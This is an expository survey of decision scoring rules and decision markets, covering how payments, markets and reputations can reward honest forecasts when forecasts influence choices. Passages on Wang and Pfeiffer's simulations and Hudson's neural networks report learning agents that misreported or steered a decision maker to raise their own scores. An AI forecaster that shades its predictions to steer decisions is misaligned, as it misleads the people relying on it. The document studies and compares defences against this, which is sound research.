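All these results assume that experts are risk-neutral, that is, they care only about the average payment and not how much it varies. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable when the sums are fairly small, but dividing by the choice probability can make them large. An expert with $10,000 in savings might accept a gamble with a 2/3 chance of winning $667 and a 1/3 chance of losing it, but might well refuse it at $6,667 and couldn't cover the loss at $66,667. A cautious expert could avoid the risk by leaving the solar forecast at 2/3, which earns zero whatever happens. The company would then build the wrong plant most of the time, even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

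The results also assume that the expert doesn't care which option the decision maker takes. Under the 90/10 rule, a lie that makes solar the favourite raises the probability that the company builds it from 10% to 90%. At $1,000 a point, telling that lie by putting wind's chance just under 1/3 costs the expert $8.89 on average. Lying is worth it if the expert would gain more than about $11 from seeing the company build solar (0.8 × $11.11 = $8.89). The company could raise the value of a point to outweigh an outside interest, but that would also raise the largest possible payments.

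Finally, the theorems concern short-sighted experts, who maximize the payment for their current forecast without thinking about later ones. In a market, an expert who can report more than once might gain by misleading other traders and then correcting them.

### Agents that learn from their payments

Experts who have to learn a score's effects by trial and error may not give the report that a theorem identifies as best. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated computer agents that adjusted their reports to increase their payments. Each round had two urns. Two thirds of the balls in a good urn were red, compared with one third in a bad urn. The decision maker tried to pick a good urn and, after picking one, learned the type of only that urn. Each agent drew a ball in private and revised the forecasts left by the agent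 before it. The payment was based on the logarithmic score and rewarded improvement on the previous forecast.

Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents learned to make accurate forecasts under a 90/10 rule and the decision score, and did about as well as a single agent that saw all the balls. The decision maker still picked good urns less often than an ideal one would have, because the rule required it to pick the worse-looking urn 10% of the time.

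Wang and Pfeiffer then made the decision maker always pick the urn with the better forecast. In most runs, a single agent still learned to report honestly. In others, it learned a version of the lie about wind. After drawing a red ball from one urn, it reported that urn honestly but lowered its forecast for the other, even though it had no new information about it. This made the decision maker more likely to pick the urn that could earn the agent a payment.

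The agent could also have profited from lying after a blue ball, but the simulated agents didn't learn to. A blue ball makes the urn it came from look worse, so the agent has to lower the other urn's forecast a long way to change the choice. The agents learned by small adjustments, and a smaller lie reduces the payment because it only makes the forecast for the chosen urn less accurate.

In simulations with three agents and the same fixed rule, the first agent learned to exaggerate both urns' chances of being good. The others corrected the exaggeration, so the final forecasts were fairly accurate and the decisions were about as good as under the 90/10 rule. However, the first agent earned much more than the others, while all three earned nearly the same amount under the 90/10 rule.

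These results are weak evidence that a fixed rule is safe. Under that rule, the honest single agents could have earned more by lying, and Wang and Pfeiffer attribute this to the limits of the learning method. An adviser that can directly calculate the effect of a large lie would not have to find such a lie by small steps.

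## Rewarding good advice without choosing at random

The decision score rewards honest forecasts only if the company sometimes builds the plant that looks worse. Other payment rules let the company always build the plant that looks better, but it usually learns less about the plant it doesn't build or has to assume more about its experts.

### Paying a share of the profit

In the simplest of these payment schemes, the company asks one expert which plant to build and pays them a percentage of the profit. An expert who receives 1% of the profit does best by recommending the plant with the highest expected profit, which is what the company wants. Chen and colleagues point out that the company can then always follow the recommendation. Even a tiny share is enough if the expert already has the relevant knowledge and no other stake in the decision.

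This works for any decision maker who maximizes an expected value, but some have other preferences. Suppose a regional council must give a power plant to one of two towns and thinks a coin toss would be fairer than picking either. No payment for results can make an expert strictly prefer the coin toss, because its expected payment is never higher than that of the better-paying town. Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from a technicality, a suitable payment exists if and only if some convex function ranks the possible probability distributions over results as the decision maker does. A convex function never gives a mixture of two distributions a higher value than both of them, so it can't rank the coin toss above both towns. The condition is necessary because each report's expected payment is linear in the probabilities. An expert who picks the best-paying report therefore ranks distributions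 by the maximum of linear functions, which is convex.

Paying the expert a share of the profit gives them no reason to forecast accurately. Adding a proper score for the recommended option's forecast would reward accuracy, but it would also bring back the motive to recommend whatever is easy to predict. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that never discourages the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended option's results, their expected value to the decision maker.

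The company can learn that expected value by selling shares at a range of prices. Suppose it offers tickets that each pay $100 if the recommended plant makes a profit. The first ticket costs $1, the second $2, and so on. An expert who recommends wind, with a 40% chance of profit, values each ticket at $40 and so buys about 40, for an expected gain of $780. Recommending solar, with a 1/3 chance, would bring an expected gain of only $539. The expert therefore gains most by recommending the better plant, and the number of tickets bought shows how good the expert thinks it is. If several experts take part, the company should not let any of them bet against the project, because they could then profit from bad advice.

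A tiny share is not enough if the expert first has to do expensive research. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), study a company that doesn't know what research its experts could do or what it would cost them. The company's *regret* is how far its result falls short of the best possible one, in which it would know the costs and reimburse them. With one expert, the company minimizes its worst-case regret by paying the expert half of any profit above what it could expect without advice.

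For example, suppose research would raise the expected profit by $900,000, and a single expert gets half of the extra profit. If the research costs the expert nothing, the company gives away $450,000 that it could have kept. If it costs slightly more than $450,000, the expert won't do it, and the company misses a net gain of almost $450,000. A smaller share would reduce the first loss but increase the second. With $n$ experts, each should get $1/(n+1)$ of the extra profit, so a company with two experts keeps a third. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment, even one that also rewards forecasts, has as low a worst-case regret. This result assumes that the company knows nothing about the costs. A company that knows research is cheap can offer much less. With several experts, the result also assumes that they settle on the equilibrium that is best for the company, although they might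 all do nothing because each expects the others to do nothing.

An expert with such a contract owes money when the profit falls short. An expert whose research shows that every option is poor may therefore want to withdraw, and the contract won't work if the law limits what the expert can lose. These problems disappear if the company can always reject every option and neither gain nor lose. The company also has to state its objective in measurable terms. An expert paid a share of the profit has no reason to consider local jobs, even if the company also cares about them.

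### Scoring success more generously than failure

Ordinary proper scores encourage steering because they reward a confident forecast of failure as much as a confident forecast of success. Othman and Sandholm's remedy is an asymmetric score. If the expert gives the chosen option a chance $p$ of success, the expert receives

$$1 - (1-p)^2 \text{ on success}, \qquad -p^2 \text{ on failure}.$$

An expert who reports $p$ but believes the chance of success is $q$ expects a reward of $2qp - p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$. The best report is therefore $p = q$, which gives an expected reward of $q^2$. Because $q^2$ rises with $q$, the expert also wants the decision maker to take the option they think is most likely to succeed. If the expert's beliefs are 0.5 for one option and 0.25 for another, they expect 0.25 from reporting honestly and at most 0.0625 from steering the decision maker to the worse option.

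This is another way of selling shares. Reporting $p$ amounts to buying $2p$ tickets, each worth one point on success, for a total price of $p^2$. The company learns both the recommended option's chance of success and its expected value, because with only two possible results each determines the other. It still can't trust the forecast for the other option, because an expert who recommends wind at 40% could report any lower chance for solar without affecting the payment.

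The asymmetric score is safe for a single expert, but experts who are paid in turn for improving on a standing forecast can gain by being dishonest. In the earlier case of the solar correction, an expert who also calls wind hopeless expects to earn 1/9, half the gain under the quadratic score, but would earn nothing by being honest.

### Recommenders who don't know what the others will say

A group of advisers can have a strict incentive to be honest without random choice if they all report at the same time. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021) propose this in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* for small loans in poor communities, where neighbours may know who is likely to repay. They offer it as a counterpoint to the theorem that honest forecasts for every option require a rule that gives each option some chance of being chosen. The lender's rule is deterministic, but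 recommenders don't know each other's reports, so they are unsure which loans the lender will make. To each recommender, any borrower might get a loan and so lead to a payment for the recommender.

Their first mechanism is for a lender with enough money for every promising borrower. It pays recommenders an asymmetric score for each loan the lender makes. A recommender's expected score is zero if their estimate of the borrower's chance of repaying equals the lowest report that would get the loan approved, given everyone else's reports. A recommender with a lower estimate would expect to lose money by pushing the loan through. Honesty is strictly best if the others' reports might secure the loan even when this recommender reports a zero chance of repayment.

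The mechanism fails when money is short. In York and colleagues' example, three recommenders advise on two borrowers, and the lender averages their reports but can make only one loan. If everyone reports honestly, the averages are 57% for the first borrower and 55% for the second, so the first gets the loan. The second recommender's own estimates are 40% and 85%. This recommender expects a payoff of 0.07 from reporting them honestly, but 0.17 from reporting zero for the first borrower so that the second gets the loan.

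Their second mechanism solves this with a charge borrowed from auction theory. Each recommender earns a fixed amount if a loan is repaid, but pays for any loss that their report causes the other recommenders. This loss is calculated from the others' reports and the lender's minimum standard. Suppose the fixed amount in the example is 1/3 and the lender requires at least a 50% chance of repayment. The second recommender now expects to earn 0.067 by reporting honestly and 0.050 by lying. The mechanism requires the lender to average the reports without giving any recommender too much weight.

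Both mechanisms require that recommenders don't share their reports beforehand and don't care who gets a loan. The second condition is doubtful in a village, where some recommenders may be related to the borrowers. A first deployment with 100 agricultural borrowers was under way in Uganda when York and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Compensating an adviser who has a favourite

If the decision maker knows what an adviser would gain from each decision, it can subtract that gain from the adviser's payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor whose weather forecaster is related to the owner of a banquet hall. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the hall if rain is likely enough, and in the park otherwise.

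Suppose the mayor chooses the hall when the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, and the forecaster would value that choice at $100. The mayor pays a quadratic score at $1,000 a point. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% expects $520 from reporting it honestly. Reporting just above 50% lowers the expected score to $500 but secures the hall, for a total of $600. If the mayor deducts $100 whenever she chooses the hall, the false report is worth only $500, less than the $520 from honesty. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for a forecaster with a stake in the decision is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from that decision.

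The forecaster may still prefer to stay silent if the mayor would choose the hall without a forecast. Silence would then bring the forecaster the $100 benefit, while an honest forecast, at $100 a point, would earn only $52. The mayor can fix this by adding $100 when she chooses the park instead of deducting $100 when she chooses the hall. The difference between the two choices stays the same, but the forecaster no longer loses by taking part.

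The mayor needs only a rough idea of the adviser's interests. If she knows the adviser's benefit from each choice to within a range of $40, and always uses the midpoint, Boutilier's bound limits the gain from lying to $40. At $1,000 per point of score, that gain is less than the penalty for moving the forecast by more than about 14 percentage points. A smaller lie can change the decision only when the honest forecast is near the mayor's threshold, where she has the least to lose from a wrong choice.

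The mayor can see whether it rained wherever she holds the ceremony, so she can always score the forecast. Boutilier's model therefore doesn't address the problem that the outcome of an untaken option is never observed. A company could also subtract the expert's personal gain from an asymmetric score or a share of the profit, leaving the payment as the expert's only motive. But the company would need to know what the expert stood to gain, and an expert with a private interest has reason to conceal it.

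### Forecasting a proxy

The company can also get around the missing result by scoring forecasts of something it will see whichever plant it builds. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer suppose the company has some rough evidence of its own, which they call a signal. The experts forecast this signal and the company scores them on it, so their payment no longer depends on the decision.

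For example, suppose the company has secretly surveyed one of its two sites. A survey comes out favourable with probability 2/3 if the plant would make a profit and 1/3 if it would not, the same odds as in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations. An expert who gives wind a 40% chance of profit should put the chance of a favourable wind survey at

$$0.4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.467.$$

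For solar, with a 1/3 chance of profit, the figure is 0.444. The company can work back from these numbers to the experts' beliefs, add its own evidence and build the better plant. Experts who don't know which site the company surveyed have reason to forecast both honestly. But the incentive is weak because the survey is only loosely related to profit. Calling wind hopeless lowered an expert's expected score by 0.32 when the company scored forecasts against the wind plant's result, but lowers it by only 0.036 when the company scores them against the survey.

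If the company has no signal, it can give one expert a share of the profit in return for their signal, and ask the other experts to forecast it. Or it can set two experts apart and reward them for agreeing, using their earlier reports to penalize uninformative agreement. The second method doesn't require waiting for the plant's accounts. Both methods fail if the experts who supply the signal collude with those who forecast it.

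All three versions assume that the signals are independent, apart from what they reveal about the options. Suppose an expert knows that the company surveyed the wind site in an unusually windy month. The expert's honest forecast of the survey result is then high, and the company will take it as good news about wind. Wang and Pfeiffer report that, in simulations of the first version, learning agents performed about as well as a statistical model given all the agents' information. The simulated signals were independent by design, so the results don't show how well the method would work when signals share errors.

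### Scoring experts against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes paying each expert for being more accurate than the others. If the company takes option $a$ and result $\omega$ follows, expert $i$ out of $n$ receives

$$S(r_{i,a}, \omega) - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} S(r_{j,a}, \omega),$$

where $r_{i,a}$ is expert $i$'s forecast for that option and $S$ is a strictly proper score that treats all results alike. With two experts, this is one expert's score minus the other's. The payments always add up to zero, so an option that is easy to predict raises both scores and benefits neither expert.

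The company combines the forecasts with an *optimistic* rule. For each option it considers only the most favourable forecast, and it takes the option whose most favourable forecast is best. Hudson proves that, with at least two experts, every equilibrium then leads to the option the decision maker would prefer if it knew the truth, and every expert forecasts that option honestly. (In an equilibrium, no expert can gain by changing their own report alone.)

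The proof starts from the fact that everyone expects a score of zero in equilibrium. With two experts, this is because either could get zero by copying the other. Suppose both know the true chances, 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and one calls wind hopeless. If the other is honest, the optimistic rule still selects wind, and the liar expects to lose 0.32 to the honest expert. If both call wind hopeless, the company builds solar and both expect zero, but either could gain 0.32 by telling the truth. Exaggeration also fails, because if one expert gets solar built by claiming it has an 80% chance, the other can report 1/3 without changing the decision and win on accuracy.

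Forecasts for the untaken option don't affect the payments, so experts can be somewhat wrong about solar without being paid less, but they can't be wildly wrong. If one expert puts solar at zero, the other can put it at 41%, just above wind, so that the company builds solar. The second expert then expects to gain 0.21 because 41% is much closer to the truth than zero.

The theorem assumes that all experts know the true probabilities. If the first expert in this example honestly but mistakenly puts solar's chance at zero, the second can still gain 0.21 by exaggerating that chance, and the company ends up with the worse plant. Experts who disagree may therefore have a motive to steer the decision towards options where they expect to beat each other. Hudson lists the case where experts have different information as a question for future theory.

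Hudson also proves that any mechanism that has these guarantees and treats all options, results and experts symmetrically must use a zero-sum score. The asymmetric score doesn't have to be zero-sum because it specifies which outcome is good. Symmetry is useful when a decision maker can compare forecasts but can't write down a value for every possible result.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that forecast the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities from the action and eight variables describing the situation. Hudson deliberately let the training process account for how forecasts influenced the simulated decision maker. With ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions improved early, then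 fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two different forecasts from the same network reduced the steering faster, and by more, than training in which forecasts could not affect the choice. Hudson made the two forecasts differ by randomly switching off parts of the network, so the result is mild evidence that small disagreements do no harm. But the simulated decision maker chose partly at random, favouring the better-looking actions, so the experiments don't directly test the deterministic rule in the theorem.

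### The five payments compared

| Payment | What it elicits | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of realized value | The best option, and its expected value if the company sells shares at a range of prices | A measurable objective and an expert who can bear losses | Gives no trustworthy probabilities, and may cost half the gain or more when research costs are unknown |
| Asymmetric score | The best option and its chance of success | One expert, and two results of which one is good | Experts paid for improving on earlier forecasts can profit from steering |
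| Compensation rule | An honest forecast from an adviser with a favourite decision | Known interests, and an event that the decision doesn't affect | Hidden interests restore the motive to lie, and untaken options remain unscored |
| Proxy scoring | Forecasts of a signal, from which the company infers each option's prospects | Independent signals and no collusion | Experts also forecast the signal's errors, and weak signals give weak incentives |
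| Zero-sum joint scoring | The best option and an honest forecast for it | At least two experts, who all know the true probabilities | Experts who disagree can profit from steering |

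## Using a market to choose between options

A company that doesn't know which experts to ask can let anybody bet on its options and then choose by the prices. In Hanson's design, the company names an outcome and opens one market for each option. Suppose it is choosing between a wind plant and a solar plant, and the outcome is a profit in the plant's third year. A wind ticket pays $1 if the company builds wind and makes a profit that year, and nothing if it builds wind and makes a loss. If it builds solar, the organizer refunds everyone who traded wind tickets. Traders who put wind's chance of profit at 40% will buy tickets for less than 40 cents and sell them for more, so the price should settle near the traders' combined estimate. On a date announced beforehand, the company builds the plant whose tickets have the higher price, and the organizer settles those tickets when the third-year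 accounts appear.

An organizer can get the same information without refunds by selling contracts on combinations of events, as Hanson describes in the 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*. Suppose one contract costs 6 cents and pays $1 if a country moves its troops and war follows. Another costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the country moves its troops, whether or not war follows. The implied chance of war after a troop movement is then 6/30, or 20%.

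In a 2014 conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy, Hanson suggested that an aid organization could use such markets to compare projects by how much they would reduce mortality. He calls the use of decision markets for government *futarchy*. Voters would still define national welfare through the usual democratic process, but markets would determine which policies to adopt to improve it.

Ordinary prediction markets already contain some of this information. Marginal Revolution's *from prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) estimates that Platner, a Democratic candidate, was lowering his party's chance of winning an election by about 10 percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The estimate comes from how the price of a Democratic win moved with the price of his withdrawal. If the chance of withdrawal rose by 20 points and the chance of winning by 2, the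 implied difference would be 10 points. This reasoning fails if the news that moved the prices also changed the party's prospects in another way. Conditional contracts would directly give the party's chances of winning if he withdrew and if he stayed, but their difference might still not be the effect of withdrawing.

### Decision selection bias

Suppose a board is deciding whether to keep its chief executive. The firm is equally likely to be in a good or a bad state. The board knows which state it is in, but traders don't. The table gives the share price that would follow each choice.

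| | Keep | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | 120 | 115 |
| Bad state | 60 | 90 |
| Average over both states | 90 | 102.5 |
| Market price if the board acts on what it knows | 120 | 90 |

The board will keep the chief executive in the good state and dismiss them in the bad one. Traders expect this, so they price a share at 120 if the chief executive stays and 90 if not. Dismissal costs shareholders 5 in the good state and gains them 30 in the bad one, for an average gain of 12.5, but an outsider comparing the two prices might conclude that it costs them 30. Hanson calls this distortion *decision selection bias*.

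The prices accurately forecast what will follow each decision. The board also decides well, getting an average share price of 105 by acting on what it knows. If it followed the prices instead, it would keep the chief executive in both states and average only 90. Once traders understood that the board was following the market, they would price keeping the chief executive at 90 and dismissal at 102.5, so the prices would favor dismissal. Whether the market is a good guide therefore depends on how traders expect the board to decide.

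The bias doesn't always reverse the ranking. If dismissal were worth 90 in the good state and 70 in the bad one, the prices would be 120 for keeping and 70 for dismissal, while the true averages would be 90 and 80. The prices would exaggerate the difference fivefold, but the better option would still have the higher price. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson draws several possible patterns of correlation between two options' values and argues that serious distortion is rare. His drawings can't show how often real decisions follow each pattern.

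The bias can arise even when the decision maker has no private information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) describes a hypothetical market on whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would affect the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. Everybody knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states. In two of them, an attack happens whoever wins, so the election makes no difference. But Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The conditional prices are therefore 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush, and a voter who took them as causal would choose Bush for no reason. The prices differ because the election result and the attack are both related to whether the North Korean leader is overthrown.

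A market organizer could correct for this by running separate markets for "overthrown" and "not overthrown" and averaging their prices. But ten such yes-or-no factors would require markets for 1,024 combinations, nearly all of which would end in refunds. The post instead recommends committing in advance to choosing the president by the market prices alone.

### The coin experiment

The blogger Dynomight argues that even when a market's prices determine the decision, conditional prices show correlation and not causation, for much the same reason that observational statistics do. In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market.

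Traders bet on two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always landed heads and a 41% chance of being one that always landed tails. A day before the markets closed, the organizer would reveal which side coin B always landed on. The organizer would then flip whichever coin had the higher price at the close and cancel all bets on the other. Coin A was the better choice given what traders knew at the start, but according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of coin B soon rose to about 90%. A user created more markets based on the first two to try to correct this, but the gap remained.

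The traders were behaving sensibly. If coin B turned out to be all heads, its price would go to the top and each ticket would pay $1. If it was all tails, the price would collapse and the organizer would refund everybody. A ticket at any price below $1 was therefore a good purchase, as long as the market could be relied on to pick the right coin after the announcement. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, allows for some chance $\alpha$ that it would pick the wrong one. A fair price for coin B is then

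$$\frac{0.59(1-\alpha)}{0.59(1-\alpha) + 0.41\alpha},$$

which is 90 cents when $\alpha$ is about 14%.

Hanson accepts the result but thinks the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and somebody uses that information to decide. In the coin market, only the early prices were wrong. By the close, traders knew what coin B was, and the prices correctly showed which coin to flip.

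Dynomight's answer was a version in which the bias could last until the close. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals coin B's type, and any other number does nothing. The close and the announcement are equally likely to come first. If the close comes first, the market flips coin B, which has a 59% chance of heads. If the announcement comes first, coin B is flipped only if it is all heads. The fair price is therefore

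$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.59 + 0.5 \times 0.59}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.59} = 0.74,$$

well above coin A's 60 cents. The mistake costs only one percentage point here, but it could be larger. A trick coin with a 45% chance of being all heads would trade at 62 cents and still beat coin A.

Hanson would avoid this by holding a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins. If traders wanted to see the announcement first, they could make "wait" the winner, and the organizer would cancel the bets on both coins. No new information could then emerge between a bet on coin B and the flip that settles it. For ordinary decision markets, he recommends letting insiders trade, announcing the moment of decision shortly beforehand, and using prices from a short, known period. These precautions take little effort, but the board must be willing to let its members bet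 on what they know, and it must learn nothing important between the last trade and the vote.

### Deciding at random now and then

Random choice removes the bias because a coin toss can't reflect hidden information. However, the random cases need their own prices. Suppose the board tosses a coin in 5% of cases and otherwise acts on what it knows. If a single market covers both kinds of case, the price for keeping the chief executive falls only from 120 to 118.5, and the price for dismissal rises only from 90 to 90.6. The board would have to toss a coin in more than 70% of cases before the right option had the higher price.

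Hanson once proposed rolling two dice and, if both showed one, tossing a coin to make the decision. Contracts that count only when the dice show double ones would have the correct prices of 90 and 102.5. But double ones come up once in 36 rolls, and the coin then picks each option half the time, so the organizer refunds 71 of every 72 bets. A trader who finds a contract priced 10% too low can expect to make only about 14 cents for every $100 staked, while $100 left in the bank for a month at 4% interest would earn 33 cents. Traders could tie up less money by pledging lottery tickets that pay out only when their bets count. A ticket that pays $100 in one case out of 72 should cost about $1.39.

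Hanson's newer proposal is to reject at random about 5% of the changes that the decision maker would otherwise accept. He expects this to do much less harm than randomly imposing changes that nobody wanted. A commenter on the post asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random draw, and the board's case suggests that it would. Suppose the proposed change is to dismiss the chief executive, which the board would accept only in the bad state, and one in 20 of those dismissals is rejected at random. An ordinary market would price keeping the chief executive at 117, because most cases in which they stay are still in the good state. A market that counted only random rejections would price it at 60. An accepted dismissal leads to 90, so the comparison correctly shows that the dismissals the board makes are worth 30 each. It can't show what dismissal would do in the good state,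 where the board never chooses it.

Getting this information means an expected loss of 5% of 30, or 1.5, per accepted dismissal. The loss would be much larger for a change like an emergency loan to a failing bank, where doing nothing is the drastic option.

Rare settlement also makes it cheaper to manipulate the decision. Suppose a city picks between two bidders for a contract at random in 1% of cases, and bets count only in those cases. In the other 99%, it chooses the bidder with the higher market price 80% of the time. A bad contractor who keeps its own price higher wins the contract this second way in 79.2% of all cases, while its bets count in only 0.5%. If the contract is worth $1 million in profit, the contractor could risk losing $158 million on those bets and still break even on average, leaving aside the cost of tying up the money. Traders who want to correct the price have to risk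 similar sums with no contract to gain.

### Whether the market can create its own bias

By 2026, critics had extended the argument to markets with no outside secret and no later announcement. Suppose the economy is equally likely to turn out good (100) or bad (50), and a city is considering a useless monument that would lower either figure by 5. Traders come to believe that the market approves monuments mainly in good times, so they put the chance of a good economy at 80% if the monument is approved and 20% if it is rejected. A contract on welfare after approval is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 85, and one on welfare after rejection is worth 60. The market approves the monument because traders treat approval as a sign of a good economy. It might also reject a useful rescue package because people associate such packages with bad times.

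This belief is hard to sustain until the market closes if all traders have the same information. Suppose approval is at 85 and rejection at 60 with a minute to go. Everyone can see that the city will approve the monument, so they can no longer learn anything about the economy from the approval itself, and the approval contract is worth only 70. Traders should sell it down to 70. Somebody can then buy rejection contracts at prices up to just above 70, which makes the city reject the monument and leaves the buyer with contracts worth 75. Someone replying to Dynomight argued, in effect, that a trader whose bet changes the decision can't treat the decision as news from somebody else.

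The critics' best point is that traders usually have different information, which is the reason to use a market at all. A trader who knows only part of the story can reasonably learn from the final price, but only the last person to trade knows that price. Everyone therefore has a reason to wait until the end, when there may not be enough time or money left to correct the prices. No general proof settles whether real markets would reach the correct prices. Hanson himself writes that theory has limits and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

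### Traders who exaggerate the worse option

Even when traders know everything relevant, some can profit by getting the wrong option chosen. Othman and Sandholm proved that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper score. Their result also applies to a market, because the last trader is in the same position as an expert paid for improving a standing forecast.

Suppose the market correctly gives wind a 40% chance of profit but puts solar at 5%. A trader knows that solar's chance is really 25%. Correcting the price to 25% would earn nothing, because the company would still build wind and cancel the trade. If the trader raises solar to 41% instead, the company builds solar. The new forecast is 16 points too high, but the old one was 20 points too low, so under the quadratic score the trader expects to gain

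$$2\,(0.20^2 - 0.16^2) = 0.029,$$

or $29 at $1,000 a point. The company gets a 25% chance of profit when it could have had 40%.

A later trader has no reason to undo this completely. Lowering solar to 25% would switch the choice back to wind, and the trader would not be paid for the correction. Lowering it to just above 40% earns a little, but the wrong plant is still chosen. In general, a trader gains by exaggerating an option's chance whenever the overstatement needed to get it chosen is smaller than the error in the existing price. An option whose real chance is only slightly more than half the favourite's can be chosen this way if its price was far too low.

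Dividing the score by the choice probability removes this incentive, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that this guarantee was proved for markets where people report forecasts and receive scores, and that it was unclear how to extend it to markets where people buy and sell contracts. Proxy scoring instead avoids the incentive by paying traders for forecasts of something the company will see whatever it builds.

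### Evidence on manipulation

A person with a stake in the decision may be willing to lose money in the market to influence it. Somebody who wants solar can sell wind tickets until their price falls below that of solar tickets. If the company then builds solar, the organizer refunds the wind trades, so the seller loses only the use of the money in the meantime, even if wind was the better option. Buying solar tickets to push their price up is riskier because those trades count when the company builds solar.

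People who don't worry about manipulation usually argue that other traders will quickly profit by trading against the manipulator, which restores the price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, list eight laboratory studies of manipulation. They consider these weak evidence about real markets, because the traders are usually students betting on things like the number of balls in an urn, and a laboratory can rarely run more than a few markets. Earlier field tests were also small. In 1998, Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them after about 12 minutes, and the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Another test, by Rhode and Strumpf, used 15 bets in two related markets.

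Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment covered 817 markets on Manifold, which then had around 10,000 active users. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points, or leave it alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other traders undid part of the change, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders, in busier markets, and in those where another site's market on the same question provided a second estimate.

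Manifold users in the main experiment could only convert their winnings into donations to charity, so they may have had little reason to correct a price. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore repeated the experiment in markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars one to one. The results were broadly similar. Prices moved back towards their old level, but the markets that Rasooly and Rozzi had pushed up always had a higher average price than the ones they had pushed down.

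Moving the price in a small market costs little. Manifold's markets use an automated dealer that holds "yes" and "no" shares and sets the price so that the product of the two holdings stays constant after each trade. If the dealer holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%, and a trader who spends about 106 units on "yes" shares gets 201 shares and raises the price to 55%. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the trader loses about 5 units on average. If the dealer had ten times the holdings, the same price change would cost ten times as much.

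These were ordinary prediction markets with no decision at stake, and the experiment tested only small price changes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a 5-point change may have lasted because the new price still looked plausible, so a larger change might well not last. But 5 points is enough to reverse the choice between wind at 40% and solar at 36%, and a decision market gives somebody a reason to manipulate the price.

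### Decision markets in use

Manifold users tried a decision market in a game of rock paper scissors, described in the site's newsletter under the title *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Before each round, an opponent called Tumbles secretly committed to a move. Traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the best-of-seven match if it played rock, paper or scissors in that round, and Manifold played the option with the highest price. Tumbles could bet too, except in the last 12 hours. Manifold won 4–3. Picking moves at random would have given it an even chance of winning the match, so the result is very weak evidence for the method. The game was easier to evaluate than most decisions because, once Tumbles's move was public, anybody could work out how the two rejected moves would have done in that round.

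Organizations that issue crypto tokens make decisions with real money this way. MetaDAO, for example, compares a token's price in two markets, one that counts if a proposal passes and one that counts if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* warns that a proposer can sometimes raise the "pass" price without adding matching value for token holders. Some of the proposed defences need human reviewers, and the post concludes that, for now, such a system can't safely be both automatic and open to proposals from anyone.

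When MetaDAO rejects a proposal, its members can compare the later token price with the forecast for rejection, but they can't check the forecast for acceptance, which led them to reject it. Optimism, a blockchain project, had a similar problem in 2025 when it used conditional markets to choose which applications should receive grants. If an application gets no grant but keeps operating, anyone can measure how much people use it, but not how much they would have used it with the grant. Comparing it with the funded applications doesn't show this either, because Optimism used the market to pick those for their better prospects.

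Hanson's random rejections would slowly give such organizations some direct evidence. An organization that accepts 20 proposals a year would have about one random rejection a year. Random rejections also wouldn't show whether the proposals rejected because of the market were any good. To find out, the organization would have to accept some of those proposals.

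## How judging advisers by results changes their advice

An adviser may have a reason to slant advice even when nobody pays for forecasts or bets on them. A consultant on a flat fee wants more work next year, which clients will offer only if the consultant seems able. Economists call this motive *career concerns*. In the standard model, from Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a manager's output depends on both ability and effort, and employers who see only the output use it to judge ability. The manager therefore works hard even without a bonus. In *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018), Heinsalu corrects some mathematical errors in the model and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

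An able adviser knows more than others about which options will do well. Suppose able advisers correctly predict whether a project will make a profit 80% of the time, and weak advisers 50% of the time. If a client initially thinks an adviser is equally likely to be able or weak, one correct prediction raises the client's probability that the adviser is able to 62% (0.4 / 0.65), and one wrong prediction lowers it to 29% (0.1 / 0.35). This probability is the adviser's *reputation*. The client is reasoning correctly, so the incentive would exist even without outcome bias.

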